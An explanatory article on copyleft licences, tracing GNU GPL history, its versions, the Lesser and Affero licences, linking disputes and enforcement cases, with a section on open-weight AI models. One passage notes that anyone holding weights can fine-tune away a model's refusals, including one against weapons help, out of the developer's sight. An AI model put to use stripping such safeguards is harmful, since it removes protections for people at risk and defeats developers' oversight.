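# Copyleft licences and the debate over restricting open AI models

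## What problem were free software licences meant to solve?

A free software licence is a copyright licence that lets everyone run, study, change and pass on a computer program. "Free" refers to liberty, not price. Programmers began writing such licences in the mid-1980s, after companies had started to restrict the kinds of programs that had earlier circulated openly. Some are copyleft licences, which require anyone who passes on the program, or a version of it, to do so under the same terms and to include its human-readable source code. The best known is the GNU General Public License (GPL), first written by the American programmer Richard Stallman. In the 2020s a related argument began over artificial intelligence. Some developers publish their AI models for anyone to download, others keep them private, and governments have begun to consider whether the law should restrict publication.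 Much of the vocabulary in that argument, including "open source", comes from the older dispute over software.

### Source code, copyright and licences

A programmer writes a program as source code, which is text in a programming language that other programmers can read. A compiler then translates the source code into a binary, a long string of numbers that encode instructions for the processor. The binary is all anyone needs to run the program, but it is hard to change because it lacks the names, comments and layout that help people follow what the program does. In *Free Software*, a speech at New York University, Stallman (2001) gave the example of making a program write the year with four digits, which is trivial with the source code but extremely hard without it. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?*, the standard definition from the organisation that Stallman founded, therefore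 treats source code as the "preferred form of the program for making changes in" and excludes deliberately scrambled text.

Copyright adds a legal barrier to the practical one. *Two Bits*, a cultural history of free software (Kelty, 2008), explains that whoever writes a program, or their employer, now automatically gets the rights to copy, distribute and change it. By default, then, others may not copy the program or publish an altered version. A licence is the owner's permission to do some of these things, usually on conditions. Ordinary commercial licences tend to limit what customers may do with a program, whereas free software licences mostly regulate how people pass it on. Permissive licences, such as the MIT, BSD and Apache licences, require little more than keeping the author's notice on copies, and they let companies build the code into closed products.

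A user who wants to repair or improve a program needs both its source code and permission to change it, because either is of little use without the other.

### How shared programs became proprietary

In the 1950s and 1960s, computer makers included software with their machines at no separate charge, generally with the source code, because customers had to adapt and repair it themselves. That arrangement weakened as programs grew more expensive to write. Independent software firms had to compete with the bundled programs, and in January 1969 the United States government brought an antitrust suit against IBM that challenged the bundling. Once programs were sold as separate products, their owners had a reason to guard the source code. AT&T gave universities early versions of its Unix operating system for free but did not let them redistribute it, and began charging when Unix became widely used.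 In February 1983, IBM announced that it would stop supplying source code with the software it sold.

Congress rewrote American copyright law in 1976, and a 1980 amendment confirmed that copyright covers software. Kelty notes that the courts had not yet tested these changes when programmers first had to work under them, and that few people knew what legal force an arrangement made by letter or e-mail had.

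In *RMS lecture at KTH (Sweden), 1986*, Stallman (1986) told students in Stockholm that when he arrived at the Artificial Intelligence Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1971, nobody even discussed the possibility of not sharing a program. He remembered the same attitude at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon University and even the computer maker Digital, whose programs he took, moved to the lab's own system and extended. He dated the change to the late 1970s, when Scribe, a text formatter written at Carnegie Mellon, went to a company. He worried about the incentive this created. Withholding a program had become profitable, and people who still shared theirs could not make anyone else reciprocate, so he expected them to give up one after another until only the most scrupulous were left.

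Stallman's best-known story concerns a fast laser printer that Xerox gave the lab around 1980, which jammed constantly. The lab's programmers had written the software for an earlier printer themselves, and it sent users a message when a job finished or the paper ran out. They wanted the new printer to report its jams in the same way, so that whoever was waiting could clear them. But Xerox had supplied only a binary and would not release the source code, and people went on waiting an hour or two for their pages. Stallman later visited a man at Carnegie Mellon who had the source code and asked for a copy. The man refused because he had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Stallman concluded that such agreements have victims, and resolved never to sign one for generally useful software.

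The Xerox story is Stallman's own account, and he tells it to make a moral point. It shows clearly why source code matters, but it is weaker at showing why anyone would need a new kind of licence, because Xerox never meant to share the program and no licence could have made it do so. The case for a licence came from a different program, one that its author had shared.

### The Gosling Emacs dispute

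Emacs is a text editor that users can extend with their own commands. Stallman developed the original at MIT in the mid-1970s with help from many colleagues, and gave it free of charge to anyone who would join what he called the Emacs commune. Members had to send every improvement back to him, and they could redistribute the system only complete and exactly as they had received it. These rules had little or no legal force. Those who followed them did so out of respect for Stallman or because they wanted other members' improvements.

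James Gosling, who later created the Java programming language, wrote a version of Emacs for Unix while he was a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. He too gave it away, but on different terms. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of James Gosling, part 1* (2019), he recalls putting a copyright notice on the code from the start and asking each recipient for a letter accepting his conditions. He had also learned from Scribe, but his lesson was nearly the opposite of Stallman's. The university had made trouble for Scribe's author over the rights, so Gosling concluded that a student should establish his own. Users sent him corrections and new features, which he added to later releases.

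In April 1983 Gosling announced that a company called UniPress would now sell the program and that he would stop distributing it. He wrote that copying and mailing tapes had become more than he could manage, and that he would not put Emacs in the public domain because he had seen other programs ruined there. By his later account, he had first looked for someone to maintain it without charge and had asked Stallman, who vehemently refused because the program was for Unix. UniPress was two people in a garage who agreed to keep it free for universities. The people who had contributed code were not satisfied. One of them, Fen Labalme, called the sale "a direct violation of the trust" that he and others had placed in Gosling, and Stallman called it "software sabotage".

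Five months later, on 27 September 1983, Stallman told two Unix discussion groups that he would write a complete Unix-compatible operating system called GNU, for "GNU's Not Unix", and give it to everyone who could use it (*Initial Announcement*, Stallman 1983). He wrote that the golden rule required him to share any program he liked, and that he could not in good conscience sign a non-disclosure agreement or a software licence agreement. He left his job at MIT in January 1984 to begin work on GNU. Neither a GNU licence nor the idea of copyleft existed yet.

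Stallman released GNU Emacs in March 1985, and by June users had noticed that some of its files carried Gosling's copyright notice. Stallman answered that about 5% of the program was close to an old version of Gosling's, and that he was distributing that code on behalf of Labalme, who had Gosling's permission. Labalme could not find the message giving permission. Gosling replied that two house moves had left his own records "in a shambles", and did not settle whether he had given it. UniPress announced that using or distributing GNU Emacs was "not necessarily proper", without saying whether it would sue. Stallman still said he was in the right, but he rewrote the remaining code from Gosling's version in about a week so that people would not be afraid to use the program. UniPress then said it had no objection to the new version.

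In the Computer History Museum interview, however, Gosling says that Stallman took all of the source code, edited most of the copyright notices and released the result. This partly agrees with Stallman's account, in which he started from the whole of Gosling's program and replaced nearly all of it over about six months. Gosling also claims that the first GNU Emacs matched his own line for line, which is harder to reconcile with Stallman's account or with the messages of 1985, in which people argued mostly about the code that draws the screen. He recalls that UniPress sued IBM and Digital for distributing GNU Emacs and won damages, but the only evidence for this is his recollection more than thirty years later.

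Whoever was right about the permission, everyone had relied on unwritten understandings. Gosling's contributors had no document to hold him to, and Stallman had none to show UniPress. Kelty argues that the GPL was worked out in response to this controversy, and that Stallman did not simply put a ready-made hacker ethic into legal form, as the usual story has it. Williams's book about Stallman, *Free as in Freedom* (2002), likewise finds that the dispute exposed a flaw in the commune's social contract. Consistent with this reading, a written licence for GNU Emacs replaced the commune's rules in 1985. Its text, preserved in ScanCode LicenseDB's *GNU emacs General Public License 1985*, begins with the complaint that most software companies' agreements keep users "at the mercy of those companies".

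### The four freedoms

The GNU Project's definition of free software took longer to settle. Around 1990 it listed three freedoms, numbered from 1. Its authors then saw that they had left out the most basic one, and put it in front as number 0. A program is free software if its users have all four:

- Freedom 0: to run the program as they wish, for any purpose.
- Freedom 1: to study how the program works and change it so that it does what they want. This requires the source code.
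- Freedom 2: to redistribute copies, and so help others.
- Freedom 3: to distribute copies of their own modified versions, so that the whole community can benefit. This too requires the source code.

The details are stricter than the list suggests. Under freedom 0 only the user's purpose matters, so a developer may not forbid a use they object to. A licence is not free if it rules out commercial use, or if the developer can revoke it from people who have done nothing wrong. Users must also be able to change the program privately without telling anybody. Stallman's old Emacs commune would fail that requirement, and it would also fail because it barred members from passing on altered copies. But according to the GNU Project, a program that rejects certain inputs is still free, because users may remove the code that rejects them and publish the result.

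A free licence need not be copyleft, and Stallman used the X Window System, which draws windows on Unix screens, to show what can happen when it is not. MIT released X under a permissive licence. Computer manufacturers changed perhaps a few thousand lines out of hundreds of thousands, compiled the result and shipped the binaries under the same non-disclosure terms as the rest of their Unix systems. Millions of people then had X but none of the freedoms. Gosling had closed his own version of Emacs, whereas other companies closed their copies of X, as its licence allowed. By Stallman's account, the developers of X did not mind, since they wanted their program to be popular and it was. He would have counted the same outcome as a failure for GNU, and he used copyleft to prevent it.

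### Free software and open source

The term "open source" dates from 3 February 1998. Netscape had just announced that it would give away the source code of its web browser, and the *History of the Open Source effort* relates that a small group of programmers and advocates met in Silicon Valley to take advantage of the announcement. Christine Peterson, who proposed the name, recalls in *How I coined the term 'open source'* that newcomers found "free software" confusing, and that nobody objected to it on political grounds. In *The Origins of 'Open Source'*, the programmer Eric Raymond describes the effort as in effect a marketing campaign and says the older name had done the movement "tremendous damage".

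Advocates of the new name, "open source", made a different argument. They told companies that letting outsiders read and improve their code would get them better software, and perhaps more money. This is a testable claim about how to develop software. Stallman cites a test from the early 1990s in which a researcher fed random data to comparable Unix utilities and counted how often they crashed or hung. The GNU versions were the most reliable, both then and when tested again a few years later. Stallman welcomes such results but treats them as a bonus. He holds that users are entitled to the four freedoms, and that an owner who withholds them does wrong even if the program is excellent.

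In practice the two camps mostly share the same programs and licences, and the GNU Project accepts that nearly all open source programs are free software. Not everyone on the open source side wanted to drop the moral case either. Bruce Perens, who founded the Open Source Initiative with Raymond, had meant it to introduce outsiders to free software, and a year later, in *It's Time to Talk about Free Software Again*, Perens (1999) judged that the world had now noticed. The GNU Project's *Why Open Source Misses the Point of Free Software* describes part of the community as having "splintered off" in 1998. The difference between the camps matters most when openness causes harm. Someone who defends openness for its results has to weaken that defence if the results turn out badly, while someone who defends it as a right can admit the harm and still deny that it justifies a restriction.

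### Weights, fine-tuning and hosted models

The AI models now in dispute consist mainly of weights, often many billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training until the model produces useful output. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can read them as a programmer reads source code. But they are stored as an ordinary file, and a fairly short program can load them and run the model. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further on new examples, which changes its behaviour at a small fraction of the original cost.

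Developers offer their models in two main ways. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private and runs the model on its own computers as a hosted service, answering customers' requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone may download the weights and run them. People disagree about whether such a model should also be called "open source", since its developer may keep the training data and code private.

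Suppose an archive wants to translate witness testimony about a massacre, but the model refuses because the text is too violent. If the archive has the weights, its staff can fine-tune the model on examples of such translations until it stops refusing, then run it offline for as long as they like. A customer of a hosted service can reword the request or complain to the developer. Some services sell fine-tuning, but the developer carries it out and can inspect and reject the examples. The archive can change its model, as Stallman wanted to change the printer's software. But someone else with the weights could use the same method to remove the model's refusal to help with a weapon, and the developer couldn't see this happen or take the weights back.

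## How does the GNU GPL use copyright to keep software open?

The GPL relies on copyright law instead of the unwritten understandings that failed in the Gosling Emacs dispute. An author who uses the GPL gives everyone permission to copy, change and distribute the program, on conditions that keep it free. Anyone who breaks the conditions loses that permission and infringes the author's copyright if they continue to distribute the program.

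The Free Software Foundation, the non-profit that Stallman set up to support GNU, has published three versions of the licence, in 1989, 1991 and 2007. All three use the same basic mechanism, which is easy to see in version 2, the version that still governs the Linux kernel.

### Permission with conditions

The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (1991), or GPLv2, relies mainly on two sections for its legal force. Under section 5, recipients do not have to accept the licence, since they have not signed it. But nothing else allows them to change or distribute the program, so by doing either they indicate that they accept the terms. Under section 4, people who break the terms automatically lose their rights, while anyone who received copies from them keeps theirs. An accused distributor who argues that the licence is invalid is therefore also arguing that they never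 had permission to distribute the program.

According to the Free Software Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions about the GNU Licenses*, a program's copyright holders have the power to enforce the GPL. The Foundation asks contributors to its own programs to transfer their copyright to it, because a single owner can more easily bring a case. The GPL does not bind the copyright holders, so a company that wrote a whole program can release it under the GPL and also sell it on closed terms, though it cannot take back the rights it has already given the public. Once outsiders have contributed code under the GPL, the company needs their consent to use that code on any other terms.

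### What triggers the duty to share

The GPL imposes no obligations on people who only run a program or change it in private. A company may rewrite a GPL program and install the result on thousands of its own machines without showing the code to anyone. If it gives a copy to an outsider, it must make the source code available to them, but it still does not have to send its changes to the original author.

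Under section 2(b) of GPLv2, anyone who distributes a work that contains the program, or derives from it, must license the whole work under the GPL. Section 3 requires anyone who distributes a binary to make the source code available too. They can include the source with the binary, or include a written offer, valid for at least three years, to supply it to anyone who asks, for no more than the cost of copying. Someone who shares a binary non-commercially may instead pass on the offer they received. If the binary is offered for download, it is enough to give equal access to the source from the same place.

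The source must include every module in the program and the scripts that control how to compile and install it, but it can leave out standard parts of the operating system. It must also match the version that the recipient has. The Free Software Foundation does not accept a list of changes to apply to someone else's copy of the original, because that copy may be gone a year later.

A distributor may charge any price for a program, but every buyer may then give copies away. The licence usually does not cover the program's output. A novel written in GNU Emacs belongs to the novelist, and a company can compile a closed program with a GPL compiler. The exception is a program that copies part of itself into its output. Bison, a GNU tool that generates code for parsing text, does this, and the Foundation had to give special permission for people to use the results in closed programs.

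### Direct licences and the ban on further restrictions

Suppose Ana writes a program, Ben improves it, and Carla buys a copy from Ben. Under section 6 of GPLv2, Carla automatically receives a licence to Ana's code from Ana herself. Ben cannot give Carla weaker rights to that code, because he is not the one granting them. If Ben loses his own licence for breaching it, Carla keeps hers. If Carla later breaks the terms, Ana can act against her directly, and Ben is not responsible for policing her.

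Section 6 also forbids Ben from imposing "any further restrictions" on the rights that Carla receives. Without this ban, he could give her the source code with a contract that forbade her to share it, which would satisfy section 3 but defeat its purpose. The ban means he cannot make her sign a non-disclosure agreement for the program or pay a royalty on each copy she makes. He also cannot add a term against military use, even if he has good reasons. Under version 3 of the licence, Carla could delete such a term.

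### Versions 1 and 2

The 1985 licence for GNU Emacs applied to one program, whereas any author could attach the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License, version 1* (1989) to their own work. It blocked two easy ways of making shared code proprietary. Section 3 required source code with every binary, so a company could not release only the binary, as manufacturers had done with the X Window System. Section 6 banned further restrictions, so a company could not supply the source under narrower terms of its own. Section 2(b) prevented a company from avoiding these rules by mixing GPL code with its own and licensing the mixture differently.

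Version 1 of the GPL did not address patents. Copyright protects the code itself, but a patent can cover the method it uses, so programmers can infringe a patent with code they wrote entirely themselves. Suppose an outsider holds a patent on a method that a GPL program uses, and one distributor buys a patent licence that covers only itself. Everyone else still has permission under the GPL to share the program, but they risk a patent lawsuit if they do. The distributor has in effect made the program proprietary without breaking any copyright term.

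Under section 7 of GPL version 2, a distributor who cannot satisfy both the GPL and some other obligation, such as a patent licence or a court order, may not distribute the program at all. A distributor therefore cannot keep distributing the program by reaching a private patent settlement that leaves other users exposed. This rule means a patent can drive the program off the market entirely, and section 8 lets authors exclude countries where patents have that effect. The Free Software Foundation preferred losing the program to having only one company able to supply it lawfully.

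### Version 3: locked devices

The third version of the GPL appeared on 29 June 2007, after four drafts and a year and a half of public consultation. Its most disputed change concerned TiVo, a company whose digital video recorders ran Linux. TiVo published the source code, as GPLv2 required, but its recorders checked the software for a digital signature that only the company could supply and would not run altered versions. The Free Software Foundation called this practice "tivoization".

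If Xerox had given Stallman's lab the source code for its laser printer but built the printer to reject unsigned software, he could have written the paper-jam warning he wanted but not used it.

Section 6 of GPLv3 therefore adds a duty for sellers of a "User Product", meaning a consumer product or anything made for installation in a home. The seller must supply the source code and the "Installation Information", which is whatever the owner needs to install a modified version and have it work. Depending on the design, this may be a page of instructions or a cryptographic key. If each device has its own key, the owner receives only the key for their device. Sellers need not support or guarantee modified software, and they may deny network access to a device if the modification harms the network. The duty does not apply if nobody, including the maker, can replace the device's software.

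An earlier draft's definition of a User Product referred to an American consumer warranty law, and readers abroad objected. The Free Software Foundation's *GPLv3 Final Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007) explains that the final text states the principles directly. The definition depends on how people typically use that class of product, and doubtful cases fall under the rule, so a company cannot avoid it by labelling a home recorder "for professionals". Makers of purely industrial equipment may still lock their machines. The Foundation said it limited the rule this way because the abuse was mostly in consumer goods, and that it would extend the rule if that changed.

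### Version 3: patent deals and second chances

Section 7 of version 2 had dealt with distributors who bought patent licences for themselves. Microsoft made a different kind of deal with Novell, which sold a version of GNU/Linux called SLES. The Free Software Foundation's *A Quick Guide to GPLv3* explains that in such deals Microsoft promised not to sue users over its patents as long as they got their software from a vendor that was paying Microsoft. Because the promise was made to customers, Novell could argue that it had accepted no condition that conflicted with the GPL. But people who got the same programs elsewhere had no such protection. The preamble to the Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License version 3* describes this danger, that patents could make a free program "effectively proprietary".

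In response, the seventh paragraph of section 11 of the new licence forbids companies to distribute GPLv3 software while paying for a selective patent promise of this kind. The sixth paragraph applies to the company making the promise. If that company helps to distribute a GPLv3 program and gives some recipients a patent licence, the licence automatically extends to all of them.

For tactical reasons, the Foundation then exempted deals made before 28 March 2007 from the seventh paragraph, so Novell's deal survived. Microsoft had acquired SLES coupons with no expiry date and was handing them out to customers. The Foundation argued that once Novell added GPLv3 programs to SLES, Microsoft would be helping to distribute them through the coupons and would have to extend its promise to everyone downstream. This could work only if Novell kept shipping the software and a court accepted the Foundation's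 reading that handing out coupons amounts to procuring distribution.

Distributors who break the licence by accident can regain their rights more easily under GPLv3 than under version 2. Under version 2, any violation ended a distributor's rights permanently unless the copyright holder restored them, and a typical GNU/Linux system contains the work of thousands of holders. Section 8 of version 3 restores the rights provisionally once the distributor stops the violation, and permanently if no holder complains within 60 days. A first-time violator who receives a complaint can still keep the licence by correcting the problem within 30 days.

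Version 3 also replaced the word "distribute", which has different meanings in different countries' copyright laws, with "convey", which the licence defines. Section 2 clarified that a firm may send its modified program to an outside programmer or data centre that works only on its behalf, and may require that contractor to keep the firm's own changes secret.

### Torvalds's objections

Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, rejected GPLv3 mainly because of its rules on locked devices. In a June 2007 argument on the kernel developers' mailing list, *Dual-Licensing Linux Kernel with GPL V2 and GPL V3*, Torvalds (2007) wrote that he had chosen GPLv2 fully understanding that it allowed what TiVo did. He thought his critics had invented a reading of GPLv2 that even the Foundation's own lawyer did not share.

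He also approved of TiVo's conduct. To Torvalds, the GPL was a "tit-for-tat" bargain in which developers give code and receive improved code in return, and TiVo had kept its side by publishing its changes. He thought the company had limited its hardware but left everyone's rights in the software intact, and that a software licence should not control how people design hardware. Barr, in *Torvalds versus GPLv3 DRM restrictions*, reported that he advised opponents of digital rights management (DRM), the technology that restricts how people copy or play media, to put their conditions in the licences for films, music and other content.

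A critic in the same mailing-list debate, *Dual-Licensing Linux Kernel with GPL V2 and GPL V3*, asked why TiVo had limited the hardware at all, if not to stop owners from changing the software that ran on it. In its general defence of version 3, the Free Software Foundation likewise argues that a device able to run arbitrary software is a general-purpose computer, which its owner should control. A right to modify software means little if none of the computers people own will run the modified version. The Foundation adds that the rule is narrower than its critics feared. Companies may still sign their software, and may even use GPLv3 code to build DRM, but they cannot use anti-circumvention laws to stop people from bypassing that DRM.

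Torvalds was largely right on the legal point. The Free Software Foundation itself now says such manufacturers comply with GPLv2, though it notes that GPLv2's requirement to provide installation scripts covers part of what version 3 requires. The deeper disagreement was about whom the licence should serve. A developer loses nothing, because they can run TiVo's improvements on another machine, but an owner who wants to change their own recorder can't do so.

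Torvalds still objected to the final text of GPLv3, and Linux stayed on version 2. *Linus and the GPLv3* (Upfold, 2007) quoted him in July as saying that "the anti-DRM language is still there".

### The Lesser GPL and the Affero GPL

The GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL) is a weaker copyleft licence, meant mainly for libraries, which are collections of routines that other programs call. A company may use an LGPL library in a closed program without revealing the program's source code, but the library itself must remain free and users must be able to replace it with a version they have changed. If the library is built into the program, the company must supply the program in a form that users can combine with their own version of the library. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Lesser General Public License* (2007) consists of GPLv3 plus these additional permissions.

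The Free Software Foundation regards every use of the LGPL as a retreat, though sometimes a sensible one. The licence may lead more developers to adopt a free library, but it gives up the pressure on them to make their own programs free. The Foundation decides whether to use it for each library separately, and admits that it can only speculate about how much more widely a library will be used as a result.

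Some companies run a modified program on their own servers and let the public use it over the internet. These users never receive a copy, so the ordinary GPL gives them no right to the source code. The company Affero (2002) published the Affero GPL, a modified GPL with a new section 2(d) to cover network use. The Foundation followed in 2007 with its own version, the AGPLv3.

Section 13 of the Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) requires anyone who modifies the program to offer its source code, free of charge, to all users who interact with it remotely through a network. An operator who runs the program unmodified does not have to do this. The rule applies to programs designed to take requests over a network, such as web, mail and game servers, but not to an ordinary program that someone happens to operate from a distance.

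Early drafts of GPLv3 would have let any author add a network clause to the ordinary licence. Some companies that relied on free software found the clause too burdensome and did not want to check every GPLv3 program for it, so the Foundation put it in a separate licence that these companies could easily recognise and avoid.

### Which licences can go together

Programmers often want to combine code from several projects. Two licences are compatible if a distributor can obey both at once. Compatibility with the GPL is difficult because the whole combined program must be under the GPL, with no further restrictions. The original BSD licence, for example, required an acknowledgement in advertisements for the program. Even this small requirement was a restriction not found in the GPL, so nobody could lawfully distribute a program that combined code under the two licences. The revised BSD licence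 dropped the requirement.

The same logic makes GPLv2 incompatible with GPLv3. Each licence has requirements that the other lacks, and each must cover the whole of a combined program. The Foundation had foreseen this and encouraged authors to release programs under a given version "or any later version", which lets recipients choose. Code released under GPLv2 or later can be used in a GPLv3 program, but GPLv3 code cannot be added to the Linux kernel, which is under version 2 only. Authors who omit the phrase keep control of their terms but may find them almost impossible to change, because every contributor who holds copyright would have to agree.

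Version 3 removed one important obstacle by making the GPL compatible with the permissive Apache License 2.0, which has its own terms on patents and on who bears liability. Section 7 of GPLv3 lists a few kinds of extra condition that authors may attach to code they add, and the Free Software Foundation worked with the Apache Software Foundation to make the list cover those terms. GPLv3 and AGPLv3 also contain matching permissions that let a developer combine code under both. Each part keeps its own licence, but AGPLv3's network duty applies to the combination.

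### The dispute over linking

The GPL's reach depends on where one program ends and another begins. A programmer uses a library by linking a program to it, commonly in one of two ways. Static linking copies the library's code into the finished program. Dynamic linking keeps the library in a separate file, and the computer joins the two when the program runs. People disagree about whether linking a closed program to a GPL library makes the program a derivative work of the library, which only the library's authors can permit.

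The Free Software Foundation says that linking to GPL code, whether statically or dynamically, creates a single combined work, which must be under the GPL as a whole. To decide whether two pieces of software form one program, it looks at how they communicate and what they exchange. Modules that share the same area of memory and call each other's functions almost certainly form one program. Programs that exchange messages through the operating system are normally separate, unless those messages contain complicated internal data. A plug-in is a borderline case if the main program only starts it and waits for it to finish. The Foundation concedes that judges will ultimately decide what counts as one program.

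It is hard to dispute that the GPL covers a closed program statically linked to a GPL library, because the finished file contains the library's code. The argument is weaker for dynamic linking, where a company can ship its program without the library and leave users to install the library themselves. Section 0 of GPLv2 defines a work based on the program as the GPL-licensed program itself or "any derivative work under copyright law", so the licence cannot cover more than copyright does. If the closed program contains none of the library's code and only calls its functions by name, it is not obvious that the company has copied or adapted anything.

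The Foundation replies that it makes no difference if the user puts the pieces together. On this basis it considers closed drivers for the Linux kernel a violation. But it also accepts that the GPL lets anyone make such a combination privately, so the user who does this has done nothing wrong. The claim against the company must then rest on its closed program being a derivative work before anyone has linked it to anything.

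Lawyers who favour the broad reading can point to the purpose of copyleft. The Software Freedom Law Center's *Guide to GPL Compliance* argues that developers' intentions will be frustrated if people can enhance a GPL program with closed code, "however packaged or however written". This explains why developers want the GPL to cover dynamic linking, but their intentions don't give them the power to forbid it, because a licence can set conditions only on acts that need the author's permission.

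Section 1 of GPL version 3 makes clear that the source code a distributor must supply includes any dynamically linked library the program is specifically designed to require, apart from standard system libraries. A company therefore can't withhold its improvements to a GPL program by putting them in a closed library. The opposite case, a closed program that calls a GPL library, still depends on copyright law.

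### One program, four uses

Suppose a firm improves a program that detects movement in video. The firm might use it to watch its own warehouses, build it into a home security camera, offer it through a website where customers upload recordings, or combine it with a closed face-recognition module in a single program. The firm's duties depend on which licence the original authors chose.

| What the firm does | GPLv2 | GPLv3 | AGPLv3 |
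|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Uses it internally | None | None | Offer the source to anyone who uses it over a network, apparently including staff |
| (b) Sells a camera containing it | Pass on the licence, with the source or a written offer of it | As GPLv2, plus whatever owners need to install a changed version | As GPLv3, plus an offer of source to people who use the camera's program over a network |
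| (c) Runs it as a web service | None | None | Offer every user the source free of charge |
| (d) Joins it to closed code | None while the firm keeps it private; if it passes on copies, license the whole under GPLv2 and supply all the source | The same, under GPLv3 | The same, under AGPLv3, and offer all the source to network users even if no copy leaves the firm |

AGPLv3 makes no exception for employees, so on its wording a firm that uses a program internally must offer the source to employees who reach the program through the company network. If the firm sends the program to a contractor's own premises, the Free Software Foundation treats this as distribution, although its lawyers thought the position under GPLv2 was unclear. GPLv3 and AGPLv3 expressly allow a firm to send the program to contractors who work only on its behalf.

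Versions 2 and 3 differ most in how they treat the camera. GPLv2 lets the firm publish its source and still build a camera that rejects altered software. GPLv3 requires the firm to give each owner the means to install a changed version, because a home camera is a User Product. Neither licence requires the firm to post the code publicly, though any customer may do so.

A firm that runs a GPL program as a web service does not have to share the source code under GPLv2 or GPLv3, as long as the program stays on the firm's servers. Many websites also send small programs to the visitor's browser. If one of those is under the GPL, the visitor has received a copy and is entitled to its source code.

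The closed module causes the most trouble if it belongs to another company, because the firm has no right to release the module's source. It therefore cannot meet the GPL's terms and may not distribute the combination. It could instead run face recognition as a separate program that exchanges simple messages with the GPL one, and sell the two side by side. If the firm ships the combined program anyway, it infringes copyright, but the module does not automatically become free software. The firm can end the infringement by withdrawing the product or replacing the GPL code with its own.

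## Have copyleft licences held up in court and in practice?

In theory, a firm that ships GPL code without the source infringes copyright and must either comply or stop. For years nobody knew whether judges would agree. In a 2002 case between the database company MySQL and Progress Software, an American court issued an order about trademarks but did not rule on the licence. Once courts began to rule on the question, much depended on whether they read the duty to share source code as a condition of the copyright permission or as a promise given in return for it.

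### Conditions and promises

If a licence reads "you may copy this program provided that you supply the source code", supplying the source is a condition of the permission to copy, so a company that copies the program and withholds the source infringes copyright. If the licence reads "you may copy this program, and you agree to supply the source code", the company arguably keeps its permission even if it withholds the source. It has then broken a promise, which is a matter for contract law.

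What a court can order depends on whether it treats the case as one of copyright or contract. In the United States, a copyright owner can ask for an injunction against further sales and, if they registered the work in time, for up to $150,000 per work in wilful cases, without proving any loss. Contract law mostly compensates people for what they lost, and it's hard to put a value on source code that should have been free. But while a judge in a copyright case will normally only stop the sales, a judge in a contract case may order the company to hand over what it promised, a remedy called specific performance.

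The distinction between copyright and contract also affects who can sue. Only the owner of a copyright, or someone with exclusive rights under it, can sue for infringement. The parties to a contract can enforce it, and sometimes so can an outsider they meant to benefit. Someone who buys a television containing copyleft software therefore cannot sue for copyright infringement, but might be able to enforce the licence as a contract.

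### Copyright owners in court

Harald Welte, one of the developers of the Linux kernel's firewall code, brought the first case to test the GPL itself. Sitecom was selling a wireless router that ran this code without providing the source or the text of the licence. In April 2004 a Munich court barred the company from distributing the code unless it complied with the licence, and confirmed the order on 19 May after hearing Sitecom's objections. The judges treated the GPL as a set of standard business terms and held that Sitecom had automatically lost its rights under the licence when it broke those terms. They added that Sitecom would gain nothing if the terms were invalid, because it would then have no licence at all. Welte pursued other firms through the gpl-violations.org project, which had closed a hundred cases by mid-2006, mostly out of court.

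The leading American decision is *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held in August 2008 that violating the terms of a free licence can infringe copyright. Robert Jacobsen and other hobbyists had written a program for controlling model trains and released it under the Artistic License, an older free licence with milder terms than the GPL. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product without the authors' names or copyright notices. A district judge thought this was at most a breach of contract and refused an injunction. The appeals court disagreed because the licence granted its permissions "provided that" users met certain terms, and under California law those words usually create a condition. It also rejected the idea that authors who charge nothing have no economic interest to protect, since they may gain reputation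 and improvements to their code. When the case went back, Jacobsen still failed to get a preliminary injunction because he had not shown enough evidence of harm. Katzer settled in 2010, accepting a permanent injunction and paying $100,000.

*Jacobsen* was not a GPL case, but GPLv2 uses the same words, "provided that", in both of the sections that require source code.

The first American suits over the GPL involved BusyBox, a compact set of Unix commands that many makers put in routers and televisions. In September 2007 the Software Freedom Law Center sued Monsoon Multimedia on behalf of two BusyBox developers. Monsoon settled within weeks, agreeing to publish the source, appoint a compliance officer and pay an undisclosed sum, and several other companies soon settled. In 2009 the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects and enforces their licences, joined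 a BusyBox developer in suing fourteen more companies, including Best Buy and Samsung. One of them, Westinghouse Digital Electronics, stopped defending itself. The judge awarded $90,000 in damages, three times the usual maximum because the infringement was wilful, plus about $47,000 in legal costs, and ordered Westinghouse to surrender its infringing televisions. Because nobody had argued the other side, the judgment is weak evidence of how a contested case would go.

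*Artifex v. Hancom* (2017) added a contract claim. Artifex offers Ghostscript, a program for processing PDF files, either under a GNU copyleft licence or for a fee. Hancom, a South Korean maker of office software, built Ghostscript into its products and neither paid nor released its source. A federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case, ruling that Artifex had adequately alleged a contract because Hancom used the program and publicly stated that it was licensed under the GPL. The commercial licence also gave Artifex a market price from which to calculate damages, which most free software authors lack. The parties settled, so no court decided whether Hancom had broken a contract.

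French courts took more than a decade to decide whether one developer could sue for copyright infringement or only for breach of contract. Entr'Ouvert, a small cooperative, wrote Lasso, a library that lets people sign in to several services with one account. The telecoms company Orange used it in a portal for the French government, and Entr'Ouvert sued in 2011. The lower courts held that it could bring only a contract claim because the parties had a licence. France's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2022, and on 14 February 2024 the Paris Court of Appeal found that Orange had infringed copyright. It awarded Entr'Ouvert €500,000 for economic loss and €150,000 for moral damage, meaning harm to the author's reputation and standing.

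None of these defendants persuaded a court that a free software licence was invalid, but plaintiffs have lost for other reasons. Christoph Hellwig, a Linux developer, sued VMware in Hamburg in 2015 for combining Linux code with its closed system. The case might have settled how far the GPL reaches into linked programs, but the court dismissed it in 2016 because Hellwig had not shown clearly enough which of the disputed code was his. He lost his appeal in 2019, and the question is still open.

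### Can a buyer demand the source code?

The Software Freedom Conservancy is suing Vizio as a purchaser rather than a copyright holder (FOSS Force, 2025), and it wants the source code more than money. It bought a Vizio smart television in 2018 and found Linux, BusyBox and other copyleft programs on it. PPC Land reports that Vizio, which Walmart now owns, made six unsuccessful attempts to supply the source code. The Conservancy says that complete source code and the scripts used to compile and install it are among the items still missing (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*).

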